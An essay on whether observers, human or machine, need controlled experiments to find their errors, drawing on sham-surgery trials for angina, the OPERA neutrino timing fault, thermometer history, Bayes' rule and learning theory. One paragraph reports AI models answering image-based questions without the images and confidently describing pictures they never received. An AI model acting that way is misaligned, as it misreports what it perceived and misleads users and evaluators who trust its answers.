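# Do all observers, human or machine, need controlled experiments to tell true ideas from false ones?

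## The argument and the terms it uses

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge. According to one of its older arguments, observers cannot tell true ideas from false ones just by watching and thinking. An observer gets limited and distorted information about the world and interprets it using assumptions that may be false. To find its errors, it needs controlled experiments, in which it changes one thing on purpose and compares the result with a case where it left that thing alone. On this argument, greater intelligence does not remove the need for experiments, so the conclusion covers machines as well as people.

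A heart operation of the 1950s for angina pectoris illustrates the argument. Angina is chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. Two arteries inside the chest wall, the internal mammary arteries, connect through small branches with the vessels of the heart, and surgeons reasoned that tying these arteries off would send more blood to the heart. According to *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion*, D. Fieschi first performed the operation in 1939, and a later group under Battezzati reported consistent improvement in patients' symptoms.

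*Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris* (Dimond, Kittle and Crockett, 1960) describes a test on eighteen patients. The surgeon picked at random which patients would have their arteries tied and which would get only the skin incision. Neither the patients nor the cardiologists who examined them knew which operation each patient had received. Every patient felt better straight after the operation. The relief wore off within a month for three of them, but the other fifteen stayed better, needing less nitroglycerin (the standard drug for the pain) and tolerating more exercise. When the surgeon released the codes, all five patients who had received only the incision were among those fifteen, and the three whose relief wore off had all had the real operation. One of the five had told the doctor he "could feel the difference the moment the arteries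 were tied off", and another had gone from fifteen nitroglycerin tablets a day to about one a week.

A separate trial by the physician Leonard Cobb and colleagues came out the same way. *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016) says that five of eight patients reported significant improvement after the real operation, and five of nine after the sham. The groups were too small to rule out a small real benefit. But patients could get much better without the tying, so their improvement was no evidence that it worked.

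The Kansas study was careful, with patients keeping daily logs and cardiologists taking 156 electrocardiograms. In those tracings, thirteen of the fifteen improved patients still showed an abnormal response to exercise, at about the same exertion as before, which suggested that their hearts were getting no more blood. But the tracings could not show whether tying the arteries dulled the pain in some other way. To find that out, the doctors had to look at patients whose arteries were intact.

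Researchers have used much the same trick on AI systems. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six standard tests of image understanding without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. When asked about missing pictures, models also described them in confident detail. So two observers are mistaken: the model, which proceeds as if it had a picture, and the person who takes a high score as proof that the model can see. Asadi and colleagues point out that neither the scores nor the models' written reasoning would reveal the problem.

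In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the researchers replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. LLaVA-Med-7B still correctly answered every question it had answered correctly with the real X-rays. Gemma-4-26B often replied that it could not answer because there was no chest. The same kind of comparison can also show that a test does depend on its images. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and videos from a new set of questions, and the score of the best model, GPT-6-astra, fell from 53.6% to 6.6%.

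### Terms

An *observer* is anything that forms beliefs about the world from incoming data, whether a cardiologist, a rat or a language model. An *observation channel* is the physical route by which the data arrive, such as an eye, a camera, a body of text or a patient's account of their pain.

Two kinds of error come in through a channel. *Noise* is random error, which shrinks when an observer averages many readings. *Systematic error* pushes every reading the same way, so averaging does not remove it. The angina reports had both. Patients have good days and bad days, which is noise, and any operation at all also seems to make them feel better, which is systematic error. Averaging the reports of a thousand patients would have removed the noise but not the systematic error.

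A *built-in assumption* is anything an observer takes for granted before seeing the data at hand. Bayesian statisticians call it a prior, and machine learning researchers usually call it an inductive bias. Anyone who credited the tying with relieving angina assumed that an incision alone would not relieve it.

*Passive observation* means collecting data without changing the thing observed. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Francesco Redi, a physician at the Medici court in Florence, did both in the 1660s, as Linda Hall Library's *Francesco Redi* (2019) recounts. Redi watched worms in old snake meat turn into flies and guessed that flies had laid the eggs. So far this was passive observation. Redi then put snake, fish, eels and veal into two sets of flasks, sealed one set and left the other open, and found worms only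 in the open flasks. (On the insects that come out of the swellings on oak leaves, Redi stayed open to the idea that the tree makes them.)

A *control* is a comparison case that differs from the test case only in the factor under study, or a step that rules out a named source of error. A *controlled experiment* compares the result of an intervention with a control. Schickore and Newman, in *Elusive Phenomena, Unwieldy Things* (2024), distinguish this comparative sense of "control" from a broader one, which is holding everything steady except what the experimenter means to change. The less steady those other conditions are, the less informative the comparison can be. They also find that the phrase "control experiment" spread only in the last decades of the nineteenth century, long after the practice.

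A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together although neither affects the other. People go to the surgeon during a bad spell of angina, and bad spells tend to pass, so surgery and recovery would be correlated even if surgery did nothing. Choosing at random who gets the real operation removes this confounder but not the effect of patients' expectations, so the other patients needed an incision too.

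*Underdetermination* occurs when several incompatible hypotheses fit all the available data equally well. For example, "Tying these arteries relieves angina" and "any chest operation relieves angina, whatever happens to the arteries" fit the records of a thousand real operations equally well.

### The five steps

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Every observation channel is limited and distorted.
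2. Every observer relies on built-in assumptions, and some of them may be false.
3. More of the same data, or harder thought about them, cannot expose all the errors that result.
4. Controlled experiments can expose those errors, and nothing else can.
5. Steps 1 to 3 hold at any level of intelligence.

It follows that every observer needs controlled experiments, however well it reasons.

Few people would dispute the claims about channels and assumptions. Step 3 is more contentious, and it depends on the word "all". Only an observer that found every one of its mistakes by thinking would be a counterexample. Step 4 makes two claims. The first is that experiments are sufficient to expose the errors, though an experimenter with a badly chosen control may well stay wrong. The second is that experiments are necessary, which a single alternative method would disprove. The five steps don't specify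 how many experiments an observer needs, so a reasoner that needed one where a human needs a thousand would still be consistent with them.

The case for step 3 is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a degree of belief in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

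P(H) is the probability the observer gives hypothesis H before seeing evidence E, and P(H | E) is the probability it should give H afterward. P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are how likely the evidence would be if H were true and if H were false.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a surgeon gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that tying the arteries relieves angina. The surgeon expects 90% of patients to improve if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false. After one patient improves, the probability that it is true rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Each patient who improves triples the odds, so after ten in a row the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis.

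All of that confidence comes from the 30% figure. Suppose that 90% of patients improve after any chest operation. Then the evidence is equally likely whether or not the tying works, and the right probability that it works is still 50% after ten patients or ten thousand. The surgeon cannot use the records to correct the 30% figure, because they include nobody who had the operation without the tying.

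A better reasoner would do somewhat better. A second surgeon might anticipate that many patients could improve even if the tying does nothing, and split the bet for that case evenly between improvement rates of 30% and 90%. As improved patients come in, this surgeon's belief in the operation rises to two-thirds and stops there, because the records fit two hypotheses equally well, that the tying works and that it does nothing but 90% of patients improve anyway. This doubt is better than false certainty, but to resolve it the surgeon has to learn how often patients improve when nothing is tied.

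### Where the argument comes from

Most of this was in print by 1620. Francis Bacon, in *The New Organon* (*Novum Organum* in Latin), described four classes of "idols", or false notions, that beset the mind:

- Idols of the tribe come from human nature itself. The understanding is like a false mirror, which mixes its own nature with the nature of things.
- Idols of the cave come from one person's temperament, schooling and reading.
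- Idols of the market place come from words that divide up the world badly.
- Idols of the theatre come from philosophical systems, which people accept as they would a stage play.

Nearly all of these are built-in assumptions. The exception is the weakness of the senses, which Bacon counted among the idols of the tribe and thought the greatest hindrance. He believed better instruments would help little and that the remedy was well-designed experiments, in which people use their senses only to judge the outcome of the experiment, then draw conclusions about nature from that outcome.

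Bacon was just as sure that cleverness would not help. He held that all the minds of all the ages, working together, could not correct an error in the mind's first steps. He compared people who rely on unaided intellect to a gang that tries to move a huge stone column with bare hands and, when it won't budge, sends for stronger men. In one place he went further and promised a method that would make all minds nearly equal, as a compass does for people drawing circles. The five steps do not require that, because everyone may need the method even if some use it better than others.

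Bacon also told a story about a temple with a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. Someone asks a visitor whether he now admits the gods' power, and the visitor asks where the pictures are of those who made vows and drowned. He is asking for a control, which a good harbour register would have provided without an experiment.

Two biologists, Torday and Baluška (2019), give a modern version of the argument in *Why control an experiment?*, an essay in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They call controlled experimentation "the only way for systematically overcoming the limits of our sensory apparatus". They were arguing against Chris Anderson (2008), who wrote *The End of Theory* when he was editor in chief of the magazine *Wired*. Anderson claimed that with enough data "Correlation is enough", and that the method of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete.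 His best example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA in samples of seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria from sequences that matched nothing in the database. Venter made a real discovery about what exists, but the angina surgeons wanted to know what would have happened without their treatment, and Anderson gives no example of data answering that kind of question.

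The reply also has weaknesses. Torday and Baluška mostly present controls as a way to separate signal from noise, but repeating measurements is enough to average out noise. Their enzyme example, a negative control that measures the background signal in an assay, is a better reason for controls, because background is a systematic error that repetition doesn't remove. They also cite Bertrand Russell's turkey, which concludes from many mornings of data that food comes at the same hour every day. On Christmas Eve, the farmer cuts its throat. The example is weak because it is hard to think of a controlled experiment that the turkey could have run.

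Torday and Baluška base their argument on the physicist David Bohm's idea that an "implicate order" lies hidden behind the world the senses present. The argument doesn't require this idea, only that a reading can differ from the thing being read. They also mistakenly credit *Novum Organum* to Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, instead of Francis Bacon, but this doesn't affect the argument.

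### What "needs" could mean

The opposing view is that the data already reaching an observer contain far more information than people get out of them, and that a good enough reasoner could use that information to find and correct its own errors without intervening in the world. The boldest version is that a superintelligence, a system that reasons much better than any human in every field, could infer the laws of physics from webcam images.

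Whether the two sides really disagree depends on what "needs" means. It may mean that controlled experiments are logically necessary, so that no possible observer could find all its errors without them, however much data and skill it had. One coherent description of an observer that could do so would refute this claim. It may mean that experiments are necessary in practice, so that an observer with the data, time and computing power actually available will keep some false beliefs unless it experiments. That could be true of medicine but false of astronomy. Or it may mean only that experiments are the most efficient method, and that other methods lead to the same knowledge but take more time or resources.

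Whether the heart operation had to be tested against a sham operation depends on the reading of "need". The sham was not logically necessary. If surgeons had sometimes opened the chest and left the arteries alone, for reasons unconnected with the patient's health, and had never told the patient, a hospital with enough of these cases could have found the answer in its files. No hospital is likely to have had such files, so the sham was necessary in practice, or close to it. It was also efficient, since fourteen sham operations in two small trials were enough to answer a question that surgeons had left open for twenty years.

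## Limits and distortions of senses and instruments

The first step of the argument is that every observation channel is limited and distorted. A channel can fall short in four ways. Its *range* is limited if some inputs produce no response, and its *resolution* is limited if slightly different inputs produce the same reading. It can also have noise and systematic error. The table gives a human and a machine example of each. The machine figures come from *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012), which compares two particle detectors under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, OPERA and the Large Volume Detector (LVD).

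| Defect | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited range | The eye responds only to light with wavelengths of roughly 380 to 750 nanometers | LVD's counters register nothing below about 0.5 million electronvolts |
| Limited resolution | To normal eyesight, two dots a meter away merge when they are less than about 0.3 mm apart | LVD's clock advances in steps of 100 nanoseconds |
| Noise | In the dark, a person sees a flash of about 100 photons roughly six times in ten and misses it the other four | LVD's timing of a single particle scatters by about 50 nanoseconds |
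| Systematic error | In the 1790s David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, timed stars about 0.8 seconds later than the Astronomer Royal did | A badly connected cable shifted OPERA's clock by about 73 nanoseconds |

An observer with limited range is ignorant of what lies outside it, but not necessarily mistaken. People who cannot see ultraviolet light are wrong only if they assume there is none. Averaging many measurements can reduce the error caused by limited resolution. In 2011 the two detectors both timed 107 particles, and the average delay between the detectors had an uncertainty of 5 nanoseconds, a twentieth of one tick of LVD's clock. The particles arrived at random moments between ticks, so the rounding errors averaged out like any other noise.

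Suppose a bathroom scale reads 0.5 kg too heavy, with a random scatter of 1 kg, and someone who weighs exactly 70 kg steps on it repeatedly. Averaging *n* readings reduces the random error to about 1/√*n* kg, which is 0.1 kg after 100 readings and 0.01 kg after 10,000. Averaging doesn't reduce the 0.5 kg error, so the average approaches 70.5 kg.

In one respect, the extra readings make the estimate worse. After a single reading of 70.5 kg, a careful person would estimate their weight at between 68.5 and 72.5 kg, a range that includes their true weight. After 100 readings, the same reasoning gives 70.3 to 70.7 kg, which does not include it. The person can't detect this error from the readings alone, because someone who weighs 70.5 kg would get the same readings on a correctly calibrated scale.

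### What calculation can recover

A cleverer person could not get the true weight out of those readings either, and a theorem of information theory explains why. Let X be the thing an observer wants to know, Y the data, and Z anything the observer computes from Y alone. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The *data-processing inequality* is

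$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X splits up in two ways:

$$I(X;Y,Z)=I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The term I(X;Z | Y) is zero, because someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from a number computed from Y. The term I(X;Y | Z) cannot be negative. So I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

In an invented example, the person starts out unsure of their weight by about 10 kg and of the scale's offset by about 0.5 kg, with a bell curve for each. One reading then gives 3.17 bits of information about the weight, and 100 readings give 4.30. Even an endless series of readings would give only 4.32 bits, however it was analyzed. If the person knew the offset exactly, the same 100 readings would give 6.64 bits.

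So the inequality means that calculation can't create information about X, though it can extract more, sometimes far more, of what is already there. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the example of someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. The product determines both primes, so by the measure above the agent already has all the information about them, but without the computing power to factor the product, it still doesn't know what they are.

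*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) bases a theory on this gap. It starts from the premise that Shannon's measure of information, used here, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper defines epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By this measure, computation can create information. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which concerns what the data contain regardless of the observer.

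An observer can also combine the data with prior knowledge W, which raises the inequality's limit to I(X;Y,W). Someone who remembers that the doctor's scale read 70.0 kg last week can start to suspect that the bathroom scale is wrong.

These limits firmly support step 3 of the argument, that more data or harder thought cannot expose every error, but only for cases where the answer is missing from the data. They don't show how common such cases are. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would need an experiment has to show that the answer is missing, and people's failure to find it in the data is weak evidence of that.

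### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 a systematic error became world news. Physicists had built the OPERA detector to study neutrinos, particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. The neutrinos came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 meters on a trip that takes light about 2.4 million nanoseconds.

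The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4. Together they come to about 10 nanoseconds, so the anomaly was six standard deviations from zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion tries.

The team had been careful. They had 16,111 neutrino events and had surveyed the distance to within 20 cm. The Swiss metrology institute had calibrated the link between the clocks at the two ends, and its German counterpart had checked it independently. The physicists had analyzed the data blind and had compared results from day and night, and from summer and the rest of the year. They wrote that they could not explain the effect by any known systematic error and deliberately offered no theory of it.

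There was already reason to doubt OPERA's result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, and the excess over light speed that OPERA reported was about 12,000 times larger than that. But the supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could in principle have been right.

One possible source of error was the length of the beam pulses. Each pulse of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a particular neutrino, so the team had to fit the spread of arrival times to the shape of the pulse. That autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and OPERA recorded 20 clean events. According to The New York Times' *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*, the neutrinos were still about 62 nanoseconds early. The repeat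 ruled out the pulse length as the cause and made the anomaly look stronger, but OPERA had timed the new neutrinos through the same cable as the old ones.

That cable was part of the link between a GPS receiver on the surface and OPERA's master clock underground. Every millisecond, a pulse of light traveled down 8.3 km of optical fiber to the clock. The team had measured the delay in 2006 by sending signals both ways, and again in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock from one end to the other. Both methods gave about 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond.

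In December 2011 the team measured the delay again and found it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable, as Adam and colleagues explain in the corrected version of their paper. Less light was getting through, so the electrical signal rose more slowly and the clock registered each pulse late. Because the clock was behind, it recorded every arrival too early, and the neutrinos appeared to have made the trip too fast.

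When the physicists reconnected the cable properly, the delay went back to 40,994 nanoseconds. They also screwed the connector in wrongly on purpose, which added about 74 nanoseconds. This was a controlled experiment because they changed only the connector.

A second fault had partly hidden the first. The oscillator in the master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made some neutrinos look late by up to 74 nanoseconds. After both faults were corrected, the neutrinos' lead over light shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, which is consistent with their traveling at the speed of light.

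The team calculated the "six standard deviations" correctly from the errors it knew about, but those did not include the loose connector.

The repair did not show how long the connector had been loose. To find out, Agafonova and colleagues used muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. On one side of the laboratory, the rock is thin enough for muons to come in almost horizontally and cross OPERA, then LVD about 160 meters away. The two detectors had recorded 306 of these muons in roughly 1,200 days. The difference between their clock readings averaged 595 nanoseconds up to August 2008 and again in early 2012, but 668 nanoseconds in between. The shift of 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, matched the delay caused by the loose connector and lasted throughout the neutrino measurements.

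ICARUS, a detector in the same laboratory as OPERA but with its own timing system, had recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses, all consistent with the speed of light. By June 2012 four experiments had measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said the result was "what we all expected deep down".

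### Comparing independent channels

The muon records challenge the claim that only controlled experiments can expose errors. Nobody set up the muons for an experiment; the physicists had been recording them to study cosmic-ray showers. The shift was already in the data before anyone announced that neutrinos were faster than light. The team looked for it only after the cable check had made them suspicious, but they could have looked first. The objection is that an observer with several independent channels can find systematic errors just by comparing them.

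This objection defeats the strongest form of the claim, because passive comparisons do reveal some systematic errors. But a comparison can show that two observers or instruments disagree without showing which one is wrong. Kinnebrook lost his job when his star timings differed from those of the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne. Astronomers later found that skilled observers routinely differ in this way, so the error could equally well have been Maskelyne's.

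Agafonova and colleagues faced the same question about OPERA and LVD. They argued that LVD was the stable one because its three internal clocks had stayed synchronized. But all three took their time from a single master clock, so an error in it would have shifted them together. The measurements on the cable answered the question much more directly.

The deeper difficulty is shared distortion. Suppose two channels have a common error *s* and separate errors *a* and *b*:

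$$\text{first reading}=X+s+a,\qquad \text{second reading}=X+s+b$$

Subtracting one channel's reading from the other's leaves *a* − *b*, because the error they share cancels. Comparing the two channels therefore can't reveal that error, however large it is. In the angina trial, a patient's expectations could affect both the reported pain and the pill count, so the two may not be independent evidence. The electrocardiogram was more independent because it depended much less on what the patient believed.

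The history of the thermometer is a harder test, because nobody could look up the true temperature. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids gave different answers. Lecture notes from NYU on Chang's book give these readings in degrees Celsius:

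| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one column can be right. To find out which, if any, an observer would have to check how evenly each liquid expands as the temperature rises, and *Tale of the Thermometer* (2020) points out that this check already requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). To measure one quantity by means of another, an observer needs the law that connects them, but testing that law requires measurements of both.

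In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, so this test can reveal errors without anyone knowing the true temperature.

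The test could not show that air thermometers were accurate, because they all contained air and would all have been off together if air expands unevenly. This is the common error *s* again. According to the NYU notes, Regnault's comparisons stopped at around 340°C. Above that, people used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judges that several of these methods were poorly established individually and that their main strength was their agreement. Such agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among air thermometers, because there is no obvious reason for a mistake about how objects cool to produce the same wrong number as a mistake about how air expands.

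Chang's history partly supports the objection. Scientists can weed out bad instruments without access to the truth, and agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions is evidence. But Regnault ran controlled experiments. He changed the glass, or the density of the air, and checked whether the reading changed, though he had no known right answer to compare it with.

### Whether calibration is a control

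Calibrating an instrument means giving it an input of known value and noting the reading. If someone puts a 20 kg reference weight on a bathroom scale a hundred times and the readings average 20.5 kg, they reveal an offset of 0.5 kg.

Checking an instrument against a known input is a control because it rules out a specific source of error. If the observer chooses the input, such as a known weight, the check is also a small controlled experiment, although it tests the instrument rather than the world. The observer can also have a control without intervening, when the known input occurs naturally, like a star whose position is already in the catalog.

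If calibration counts as a control, the claim that every observer needs controlled experiments is easier to defend, because nearly every trusted instrument has been calibrated at some point. But the claim is also weaker, because it could then mean little more than that someone must have checked the equipment.

Calibration has limits too. A check at one value may not hold at another. The mercury and water thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 but were 24 degrees apart in the middle. A check at one time may not hold later. OPERA's fiber passed two checks, in 2006 and 2007, before the shift that appeared in August 2008. The reference's own value must also be either measured with another instrument or fixed by definition. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris, so there was nothing to check that cylinder against.

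### A limit on every observer inside the universe

Engineers can reduce all of these defects. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist then at NASA, proves a limit that no engineering can remove. He starts from the fact that observing, predicting and remembering share a form. Someone sets up a device, the setup includes a yes-or-no question about the universe, and the device ends up in a state that stands for "yes" or "no".

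Suppose a device gives a yes-or-no answer in each complete possible history of the universe. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup. Wolpert proves that no device can infer every quantity.

The quantity is the device's own answer, A(*u*), which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the device is asked, "Is your answer to this question no?" The correct reply is always the opposite of A(*u*), so to be right the device would need A(*u*) = −A(*u*), which is impossible. This is true however fast the device computes and whatever the laws of physics are. Even a device whose program contains the correct answer fails, because only its final answer counts.

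According to a second theorem, two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if each can be set up in any way, regardless of the other's setup.

The first result is an exact version of the liar paradox, and its critics find it unsurprising. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought it "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits what one can predict about it. Wolpert agrees that some of the proofs are "almost trivial" and thinks they are interesting for what they imply.

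Wolpert's theorems imply little about whether observers need experiments. They rule out an observer that is guaranteed to be right about everything, however intelligent it is. They do not show that any particular channel is distorted, or that an observer will be wrong about medicine or physics. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it, and he notes that the limits often don't matter in practice because people usually care about a particular set of questions. The theorems also give no reason to prefer experiments over thought. They apply to devices that observe as well as devices that calculate, so a device that cannot work out its own contrary answer cannot find it by experiment either.

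## Built-in assumptions in perception and learning

According to the second step of the argument, every observer relies on built-in assumptions, some of which may be false. Vision shows most clearly why assumptions are necessary. A coin 2 cm across, held 2.2 m from the eye, covers the same area of sky as the moon. A gray card that reflects 40% of the light falling on it sends the eye as much light as a white card that reflects 80% under a lamp half as bright. Infinitely many combinations of size and distance, or of surface and lighting, produce the same image, so an observer could not choose among them without assuming something.

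People choose one interpretation of what they see instantly and without noticing. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, called this unconscious inference. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) summarizes his view as holding that what people see is their best guess about the world, given the sensory data and their past experience. Researchers now often write this guess as an application of Bayes' rule, with the scene as the hypothesis and the image as the evidence. The guess depends more on the prior, which is how probable each scene was before the image was seen, when the image is vaguer.

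Shading is a simple case. A disk that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disk upside down looks like a dimple. But a dimple lit from below would produce the same picture as a bump lit from above. People see the bump because they assume that light comes from above. *Where is the light?* (2009) estimates this assumption separately for each observer and finds that people differ, but tend to assume that light comes from above and to the left.

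### A preference for slow motion

Weiss and colleagues used the same approach to explain errors in judging movement. Someone who watches a straight edge through a small hole can tell how fast it moves at right angles to itself, but not whether it is also sliding along its own length, because sliding changes nothing in the view. Cells early in the visual system each cover only a small patch of the image, so their signals are ambiguous in the same way. Weiss and colleagues built a mathematical observer that combines these signals, assuming that the measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more likely than fast.

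Reduced to one dimension, the calculation is short. Suppose the measured speed is *m*, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the prior is a bell curve centered on zero speed with standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. The best estimate of the speed is then

$$v^*=m\,\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the measured speed is 10 degrees per second. The estimate is 8 if the noise is half as wide as the prior, and 5 if the two are equally wide. A faint pattern gives a less certain measurement than a bold one, so it should look slower, and people do see it as slower. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

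The model also explains an illusion. A thin, tilted rhombus moves horizontally across a screen. People see it move horizontally when it contrasts strongly with the background, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally either way. Each edge is compatible with a line of possible velocities, and the lines for different edges cross at the true one. In a thin rhombus the edges are nearly parallel, so the lines are too, and a slower, diagonal velocity lies close to both. When low contrast blurs the lines, the preference for slow motion leads people to see this diagonal velocity. The model has one adjustable number, and no setting of it predicts that people would be more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones.

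Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for the preference itself, and they assumed it had the shape of a bell curve. Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, later inferred its shape from people's judgments. According to a review by Seriès and Seitz, *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the inferred priors gave fast motion a higher probability than a bell curve does, and they varied from person to person. This method risks circularity, since a prior inferred from people's errors is bound to explain those errors. The better evidence is that one assumption accounts for many illusions that had seemed to need several different rules.

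These illusions can occur even if the assumption is generally true. If most things do move slowly, an observer who expects slow motion will be right more often than one with no expectation, but will still misjudge a faint object that moves fast. So a built-in assumption can cause errors either because it is false or because it is generally true but wrong in a particular case.

### Changing an assumption by touch

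Chickens may be unable to get rid of such an assumption. Seriès and Seitz describe a 1970 experiment in which chickens raised with light coming from below still interpreted shading the same way other chickens did.

In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004), Adams, Graf and Ernst tested whether touch could change the direction people assume light comes from. They first asked people to judge shaded disks at many orientations, which revealed each person's assumed light direction. Then they let people feel the objects as well as see them, and made the felt shapes fit a light source 30 degrees away from the assumed one, so some objects that looked like bumps felt like dimples. When people went back to judging by sight alone, their assumed light direction had moved significantly toward the new one. The training also changed how light or dark they judged an object they had not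 trained on to be.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, investigated what drives the change. Each person judged 24 orientations by sight, eight times each, and then trained with a device that pushed back against the finger to simulate a solid surface. Eleven people trained with one eye covered, so that they saw only the shading and then felt the shape. Another eleven saw the objects in 3D while they touched them. The second group had more information but learned much less. Its assumption had not shifted significantly by the end of the first day's three-hour session of training and testing, while the first group's had shifted by the first test.

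The likely reason is that 3D vision showed the second group the shape at once, so they never made a mistake, while the touch-only group kept seeing a bump and then feeling a dimple. To check this, the researchers tested ten more people without touch, showing them the 3D view only at intervals, after they had seen the flat shading. These people learned as much as the touch-only group. Adams and colleagues call this the "oops" factor, meaning that people revise an assumption most readily when it has just led them to a wrong answer.

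The people in training got data through a second channel rather than by running controlled experiments, and those who had only the 3D view did not touch anything. So observers can revise a built-in assumption without intervening in the world, provided some other channel contradicts it.

But the other channel can be wrong. The researchers had invented the felt shapes, which moved people away from an assumption that works well outdoors. The change was still measurable in the laboratory days later, although people had presumably spent those days mostly under overhead light, so they seem to have learned a separate rule for the laboratory. Even there, the change may not apply to every task. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports that similar training shifted the assumed light direction when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for a disk that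 differed from the others.

### Why a learning program has to assume something

A learning program's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one general rule when many fit the examples it has seen. David Wolpert showed in *The lack of a priori distinctions between learning algorithms* (1996) that every learning program needs one. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

A toy case contains the whole idea. A hidden rule takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. There are eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the right answer for seven of them. Here are two rules that fit everything it has seen:

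| Rule | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if at least two inputs are 1 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes if exactly two inputs are 1 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

With eight inputs and two possible answers to each, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. They form 128 pairs, and the two rules in a pair agree on the seven inputs the learner has seen and differ on the eighth. Because the learner has only those seven answers, it must make the same prediction for both rules in a pair, and it will be right about exactly one of them. Over all 256 rules it is right 128 times, no better than tossing a coin. Any learner, however intelligent, does only as well as one that always predicts the opposite of what seems reasonable.

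The usual objection is that nobody lives in a world where all 256 rules are equally likely. In such a world each answer would be an independent coin toss, and the past would be no guide to anything. That is true, and it is also the point of the theorem. A learner that beats chance must favor some rules over others, and the favored rules must suit the world it is in. The theorem does not imply that good assumptions are rare, or that people and machines lack them. (Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which favors rules that a short program can express, is one attempt to state a good assumption for any world.)

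An experimenter who generalizes from tested cases to untested ones needs an inductive bias just as much as a passive observer does, so the theorem does not support the view that experiments solve the problem. In the toy case, an experimenter could set all three inputs to 1 and observe the result. With thirty inputs, there are more than a billion cases, and nobody will test them all.

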